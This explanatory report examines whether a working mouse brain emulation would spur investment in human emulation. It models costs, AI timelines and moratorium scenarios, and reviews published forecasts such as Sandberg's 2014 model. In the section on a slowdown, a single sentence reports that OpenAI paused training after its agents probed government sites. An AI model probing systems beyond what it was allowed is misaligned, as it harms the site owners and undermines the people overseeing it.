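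The memo finds no meaningful contribution from neuroscience to most major AI advances since 2010, including the design behind today's language models. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would make advanced AI arrive only about a day sooner. But past experience is weak evidence of what emulation could contribute, because researchers have never come close to emulating a mammal's brain. Neuroscience might have offered AI little because researchers understood so little about the brain, and a working mouse emulation would improve that understanding.

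Investors already see value in brain-inspired AI. In June 2026 the start-up Flourish raised $500 million to develop a version that uses much less power than language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). About a fifth came from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. The round was about 140 times the size of Eon's $3.5 million seed round.

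Investors have paid large sums for AI that borrows ideas from the brain, which is probably the best recent evidence of what they would do after a mouse emulation. A working emulation would give AI developers many more ideas to borrow. The resulting surge of investment might go mostly to companies with no interest in emulating a human brain.

### How AI would speed up emulation

AI also makes emulation cheaper. In the davidad dialogue, one participant ranks the tasks by how soon AI could speed them up:

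1. tracing neurons in images, where AI has helped since about 2017
2. turning a connectome into a model of how the brain's activity changes
3. controlling microscopes so that they collect more information in less time
4. designing microscopes and machines that prepare tissue
5. manufacturing the microscopes and keeping thousands of them in repair

Advanced AI could make tracing neurons much cheaper. Experts who corrected the map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, the memo calculates, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, which would cost $3 trillion even at $10 an hour. The fastest method so far would reduce the cost to about $180 billion. The memo estimates that if software could do the job unaided, the computing would cost between $500,000 and $5 million. This would make it more plausible that a working mouse emulation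 would trigger large investment in human emulation, because one of the largest costs would become a minor one.

AI would speed up the physical work less. Each block of brain tissue takes four to five days to prepare and image, mostly because the gels and stains need time to work. Lab-grown neurons would still need months to mature, and testing whether a mouse remembers something after a month would still take a month. More machines would let researchers process more tissue at once, but wouldn't make the chemistry much faster.

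Finding out what an emulation lacks would also be hard. If its activity didn't match the brain's, AI assistants could quickly check the software, the scan and the original recordings for errors. If all of these were correct, somebody would still have to work out what the scan had left out, and perhaps invent a way to measure it. The dialogue's participants worry that a team might keep adjusting its model until it fitted the data, and never notice that the model was wrong.

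AI could also provide the money. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the companies' combined plans for data centres and other capital projects. By the memo's estimate, the equipment for a very fast human emulation programme would cost around $10 billion, or about five days of that spending. Someone made rich by AI could pay for it without expecting a profit. But the field is too small to spend that much quickly, and training people and building laboratories would take years unless AI did most of the work.

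### Three orders of events

Much depends on whether the mouse comes before or after transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people now do.

#### The mouse comes first

If a mouse emulation works while human labour is still valuable, investors have to guess whether advanced AI will arrive before human emulation does. The investor in the earlier example would spend $50 billion and would put the chance of success at 32% after a strong mouse result. Suppose $800 billion of the $1 trillion payoff would come from labour and $200 billion from life extension and medicine. If advanced AI arrives first, the investor loses the labour payoff.

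| Chance that AI arrives first | Chance of success the investor needs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 21% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 100% | impossible |

The investor still funds the human project if the chance that AI arrives first is below about 44%. Forecasts from 2026 fall on both sides of this threshold. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it arrives by then, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The survey's definition suits this question because it requires AI to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical job. If the mouse emulation worked in 2035 and human emulation took another 15 years, that 40% chance would be just low enough for an investor who believed these experts to fund the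 project.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect AI much sooner. In July 2026 they predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032, though under a different definition. An investor who believed that would probably expect AI to take over the labour market before human emulation was ready, and perhaps before a mouse emulation was. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which makes the earlier date harder to dismiss.

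#### The mouse comes after transformative AI

In this case almost nobody needs emulated workers, but emulation becomes much easier. The memo estimates that, with AI doing the research, it would take 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons behave and change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. Its estimate for the whole programme is at least six months, and more realistically over a year.

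On that schedule, a mouse emulation would come too late to trigger the investment. A funder who wanted to scan a human brain as soon as the mouse tests succeeded would have to order thousands of microscopes beforehand. The mouse emulation would then be a safety check within a programme that was already funded. If the emulation failed, the funder might delay or cancel the human scan.

Human brain emulation could still attract large investment in a world with advanced AI, if enough people wanted to live as software and AI had made them rich.

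#### The mouse comes during a slowdown

A mouse emulation would probably have the most effect on investment if governments had agreed to hold AI back. AI, the strongest competitor to human emulation, would stop improving, donors would have more time to use emulation for AI safety, and some of the AI companies' money and engineers would become available for other projects. Existing AI would remain cheaper for the work it can already do, but emulation might be the only way to copy the most skilled experts.

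According to the memo, a moratorium is the best case for funding emulation, but still a weak one. Suppose the agreement has the same chance, h, of collapsing each month, and a human emulation takes T months. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the agreement would have collapsed during those Δ months. The chance of that is roughly hΔe^(−hT), which is highest when h = 1/T and then equals Δ/(eT). The memo estimates that $100 million spent before advanced AI would save about 0.3 months of a 12-month project, so the money would have at most about a 0.9% chance of making a difference. The memo gives only a 1% chance that emulation would be useful for safety and countries would agree to a moratorium.

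These inputs are guesses, and the 12-month project assumes that very capable AI already exists when the moratorium begins. If governments stopped AI at its present level, people would have to do most of the research themselves. The moratorium might then need to last decades, but early funding could save years rather than days. Governments would also have to exempt emulation from any limit on computing, because one human emulation would use as many chips as a large AI data centre.

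A slowdown seemed more plausible by the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for industry coordination and global cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its latest models after a series of incidents, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). But neither Amodei's proposal nor OpenAI's decision binds anyone else, and days later President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

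## Forecasts of date and cost

Published forecasts for the first human brain emulation range from 2028 to the twenty-second century. They are hard to compare because some describe what would be possible with enough money and others describe what will probably happen. Few also include a date for the first mouse emulation, so most don't indicate how long after it a human one might follow.

Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, gives the most complete forecast in his essay for Asimov Press. It depends on researchers first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, which he thinks could take three to eight years. He then expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. He says either project could easily cost ten times as much, and he would allow another ten years for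 the mouse and another 20 to 50 for the human.

His human budget also relies on falling prices. In the same essay he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, which is more than he allows for the whole emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* uses the same $100 billion as its threshold for a human connectome, and $1 billion for a mouse. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, think new microscopes and software are pushing the price of a mouse connectome towards tens of millions of dollars. Schons expects that price only after the first mouse connectome, which he thinks would cost in the low hundreds of millions.

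People who want to build emulations tend to give earlier dates. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre discussed uploading a human brain within five years. According to the Foresight Institute, he thought a scan of every synapse could be finished within a year for less than $100 million. The lowest earlier estimate for the microscopes was about 28 times as much. David Dalrymple said in the same year that his plan "might work to get human uploads before 2040", given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one participant estimates that the plan would take 15 years and cost about $500 billion. In March 2026, The Decoder reported Eon Systems' two-year target for a mouse emulation. The company doesn't seem to have published a budget.

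Randal Koene, who chairs the Carboncopies Foundation, was far more cautious in Tech Brew's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Giant Step for Neuroscience* (2019). He said he would be "astonished" by even a simple mouse upload within 20 years, but also if nobody emulated a human brain in the next century. Neuroscientists who answered a 2025 survey, *What are memories made of?*, gave median dates of 2045 for emulating a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

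In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, based on 173 forecasters. Metaculus apparently has no question on mouse emulation. Its closest question about mice, on milestones in mapping the brain, had only five forecasters and showed no estimate.

| Forecast | What counts as success | Mouse | Human | Funding assumed |
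|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's model, 2014 | A runnable model made from a scanned human brain | Not modelled | Median 2064, if it ever happens | $1 million to $1 billion for computing, no limit on scanning |
| Koene, 2019 | A simple mouse upload, a human emulation | Very unlikely by 2039 | Very likely by 2119 | Not stated |
| McIntyre, 2023 | An uploaded human brain | No date | Possible by 2028, with a scan under $100 million | Not stated |
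| Dalrymple, 2023 | Human uploads | No date | Possible before 2040, for about $500 billion | Unlimited |
| Hanson, 2023 | Affordable human emulations | No date | Could begin in the next century | Not stated |
| Neuroscientists, 2025 | An emulation of at least one member of the species | 2065 (10% by 2045, 90% by 2095) | 2125 (10% by 2075, 90% by 2200) | Not specified |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | A human brain emulated in full | No estimate | November 2073 (range 2042 to 2207) | Not specified |
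| Schons, 2026 | A convincing emulation, typical of the species | 2030s, about $1 billion | Late 2040s, tens of billions | Success with a smaller brain first |
| Eon Systems, 2026 | A mouse emulation | By about March 2028, no cost given | Long-term goal, no date | Still raising money |

Schons expects a mouse emulation in the decade before the median neuroscientist thinks there is even a 10% chance of one. He is also forecasting an emulation of a typical mouse (level 4 of the 2008 scale), which is easier than the copy of a particular mouse (level 5) that the trigger claim requires. If funders wanted to see a level 5 mouse, they would have to wait longer than he forecasts.

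In June 2026, 41 forecasters on the Metaculus question *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* expected running the emulation to cost about $5,300 per hour of its experience, with a range from $90 to $236,000. That is about an eighth of the $40,000 in the 2026 memo on emulation and AI, though the forecasters may have been thinking of much later computers.

### How Sandberg's 2014 model works

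The best-known date for human emulation is an even chance by 2064. It comes from Sandberg's Monte Carlo model, which builds each of its possible futures in five steps:

1. The model draws how much detail an emulation needs. The average is a detailed electrical model of each neuron, and the draw can land on something coarser or finer. This sets the computing power required, C.
2. It draws a budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion. The draw is uniform on a logarithmic scale, B = 10^(6 + 3u) dollars with u between 0 and 1, so a budget of $1 million to $10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion. Half the budgets are below about $32 million.
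3. It draws a curve for the computing power that a dollar will buy in each future year, M(t). These curves are S-shaped and fitted to past data. The hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B is at least C.
4. It draws a year between 2014 and 2044 when research moves from small samples to scanning on an industrial scale. Scanning typically takes about ten years from then. Learning to turn scans into working models starts in the same year, but the time it takes varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years instead of ten.
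5. Human emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready: hardware, scanning or neuroscience.

In one future with made-up draws, the budget is $32 million and the hardware becomes affordable in 2058. Industrial scanning research starts in 2031, the scanner is ready in 2043, and researchers can interpret scans by 2055, so human emulation arrives in 2058. A $1 billion budget would buy about 32 times as much computing, which is five doublings. With a doubling every two years, the hardware would be affordable in 2048, but emulation would not arrive until 2055, when researchers could interpret scans, which is three years earlier than with the smaller budget.

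In a fifth of 100,000 simulated futures, computers never become good enough for human brain emulation. Of the rest, a quarter have a human emulation by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% have one before 2040. Across all the futures, the chance of a human emulation by 2064 is therefore about 40%, assuming researchers can eventually learn to interpret the scans.

The date also depends heavily on the hardware curve. With older computing data, the median date among successful futures is 2059, but 51% of futures never succeed. With a plain exponential curve instead of an S-curve, the median is 2115. Sandberg writes that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically", which is hard to reconcile with a delay of half a century.

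The choice of data also affects how much warning a mouse emulation would give. With the older data, neuroscience is the last requirement to be met in 51% of the successful futures, compared with 35% in the main version. In those futures, little time passes between the mouse emulation and the human one.

#### Where the 2064 date comes from

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly attributes the forecast of an even chance of emulation by 2064 to the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg published the model behind that forecast six years after the roadmap, and the 2064 figure comes from version 1.2 of his paper. The first two versions used older data. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom said emulation "should be possible before mid-century", as quoted by Tech Brew. That is a claim about feasibility, and its date is earlier than the model's.

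The mistake makes the date look better supported than it is, because a reader might think 2064 was the conclusion of a long technical roadmap that drew on a workshop of experts. Sandberg himself says the model's predictions should be treated with great skepticism.

#### What the budget covers

The budget covers only computing. In this version, a project can scan a human brain as soon as the method exists, whatever the scan costs, though Sandberg suggests adding a scanning budget in a later version. A project can spend at most $1 billion on computing, while the microscopes alone might cost from a few billion dollars to several hundred billion.

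Each simulated future also keeps the same budget throughout. The model doesn't include a mouse emulation, so a successful one can't lead investors to spend more. A surge of funding could plausibly bring forward the year when industrial scanning research starts, which would speed up both scanning and neuroscience, but the model draws that year at random. Its forecast of 2064 therefore doesn't support the claim that a working mouse emulation would trigger investment.

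The hardware part of the model may also be out of date. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates a running cost of about $350 million a year. If that is right, roughly the top 15% of the model's budgets could already pay for a year of computing, and well-funded projects would be delayed by scanning and neuroscience rather than hardware.

### What the other forecasts assume about money

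Schons' forecast comes closest to including the trigger claim. He expects spending to rise at least tenfold from a small brain to a mouse, and at least tenfold again from a mouse to a human. He doesn't say who would pay or whether a mouse emulation would motivate them. But a project could hardly spend tens of billions by the late 2040s unless somebody committed the money within a few years of the mouse emulation. His date for a human emulation therefore depends on either the mouse emulation or something else prompting that spending. His condition about smaller brains adds an earlier trigger, much like the one Zanichelli and colleagues expect from small animals.

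Dalrymple's 2040 date assumes the opposite order, with unlimited funding from the beginning and no need for a mouse emulation to attract it. Three years later, nobody has provided anything close to that funding, so the date no longer applies to the field as it is actually funded. It could still be a fair estimate of how long the work would take if somebody paid for it.

McIntyre wanted to experiment on simpler brains before attempting a human one, but he expected his scan to be cheap enough for a single rich donor to fund. If he were right about the cost, it would hardly matter whether a mouse emulation attracted large investment. Eon's plan, by contrast, depends on persuading investors at each stage.

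The median dates for mouse and human emulation in the neuroscientists' survey are 60 years apart, which suggests that most respondents don't expect a mouse emulation to bring a human one quickly. They might doubt that a mouse emulation would attract money, or that the money would help. The gap is only a rough guide, because the survey offered no dates between 2095 and 2125, and the difference between two medians isn't a forecast of the interval. The neuroscientists' mouse date of 2065 and Metaculus' human date of 2073 don't imply an interval of eight years, because the two groups may also disagree about the mouse date.

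Advanced AI could shorten the interval without any help from investors, but forecasters on Metaculus doubted it would do so quickly. In December 2024, 49 of them gave a 1.5% chance on the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, with a range from 0.1% to 30%. According to the 2026 memo, AI might finish the whole programme in little more than a year. Some people expect emulation fairly soon if AI is held back or proves harder than expected. A play-money market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, stood at 38% in December 2025. But it had very few traders, and a commenter who has published on emulation wrote there that he had become much more pessimistic about emulation arriving before AI.

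### The interval from mouse to human: a worked example

A simple calculation shows how much difference a surge of funding could make. All the inputs are illustrative. Suppose a mouse emulation works in 2035, after ten years of spending $100 million a year. Two kinds of work then remain before a human emulation:

- $40 billion of work that a funder can speed up by paying more, such as building microscopes, scanning and correcting the map
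- ten years of work that has to happen in order, such as testing whether slow changes in human synapses follow the expected rules, getting approval for each attempt, and finding out what is wrong with the first emulations

If the funder spends b billion dollars a year on the first kind and the second kind follows it, the interval is 10 + 40/b years. With flat funding of $100 million a year, that is 410 years. Flat funding takes so long because the human brain scan is so large. By the memo's estimate, 20 microscopes could scan a mouse brain in four years but would need 9,500 years to scan a human one.

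Costs would probably fall, however. Since 1986, the cost of mapping a neuron in small animals has halved roughly every five years, even though the field was still small. If the remaining $40 billion of work became cheaper at the same rate, spending $b billion a year would complete it in 5 × log₂(1 + 5.55/b) years.

| Yearly spending after the mouse | Interval if costs stay the same | Interval if costs halve every five years |
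|---|---|---|
| $100 million (flat) | 410 years | 39 years |
| $1 billion | 50 years | 24 years |
| $4 billion | 20 years | 16 years |
| $10 billion | 14 years | 13 years |
| $100 billion | 10 years | 10 years |

If costs fall, raising spending a hundredfold to $10 billion a year brings the human emulation forward from 2074 to 2048, which fits Schons' forecast. The same table shows that his date for a human emulation would be very hard to meet without a surge in spending. Raising spending another tenfold saves only about three more years, because by then nearly all of the interval is taken up by work that more money can't speed up.

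The length of that work matters as much as the funding. If it takes 30 years instead of ten, the interval is 59 years with flat funding and 33 years with $10 billion a year. The surge still saves 26 years, but investors have much less reason to pay for it. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a $1 trillion payoff is worth about $290 billion today if it comes after 13 years, but only about $43 billion if it comes after 33. A surge of $10 billion a year would cost about $30 billion in total. Ignoring the cost of the slower work, investors would need about a 10% chance of success to break even if that work takes ten years, and about 70% if it takes 30.

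A mouse emulation could therefore trigger a surge in investment only if it convinced investors that the slowest part of the remaining work would not take long. Success in a mouse would give them some idea of how long it took to find the plasticity rules, but very little of how long regulators would take to approve a human attempt.

### How earlier predictions have turned out

In one of the most famous predictions, made in 2005, Ray Kurzweil extrapolated trends in technology until computers could emulate a human brain, and concluded that AI with general human abilities would arrive around 2029, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports that he estimated the hardware needed by multiplying 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second by 1,000 calculations per event to get 10¹⁹ calculations a second, but thought 10¹⁶ calculations a second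 would be enough to match what each brain region does.

The hardware arrived when Kurzweil predicted, and the Fugaku supercomputer has about 40 times the computing power of his lower figure, but nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. His date for AI may still be roughly right, but AI will almost certainly arrive by a route other than brain emulation. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1% chance of being first.

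In 2009, Henry Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years, and Dalrymple later forecast an upload of the worm *C. elegans* by 2020. Neither was built. In December 2024, forecasters on the Metaculus question *By 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020) gave the worm upload a 30% chance. Ten forecasters on a related question did not expect a model that reproduces 90% of the worm's behaviour until 2063. The first question depends on whether the upload would satisfy leading computational neuroscientists, which may be easier than reproducing 90% of the worm's behaviour.

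Some predictions have been too pessimistic. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick gave the wiring and activity of a cubic millimetre of brain as an example of something impossible to obtain. The MICrONS project proved him wrong 46 years later, at least about the imaging (Zimmer 2025). Cost estimates for a mouse connectome have also fallen sharply since Wellcome's in 2023, but nobody has completed the connectome yet.

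These cases are too few to prove much, and people remember bold predictions better than careful ones. Still, the forecasts that were too early were about working models, while the one that was too late was mainly about measurement. In December 2025, Carboncopies likewise called progress in structural imaging extraordinary but said detailed recordings from living brains remained difficult. A forecast based on falling scanning costs could therefore be accurate for the scan but much too early for the emulation.

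*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, concludes from the field's poor track record that brain emulations won't arrive soon and that, if they ever arrive, it will probably be in the distant future or after advanced AI. One respondent cited the Human Brain Project's failure to reach its goals.

The next predicted dates are Eon's and McIntyre's, both in the first half of 2028. The MICrONS map took nine years, according to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025). A whole mouse brain has about 440 times the volume of the piece MICrONS mapped, so mapping one in two years would require working about 2,000 times as fast. Eon has under 18 months left, and a connectome would be only part of the emulation it has promised.
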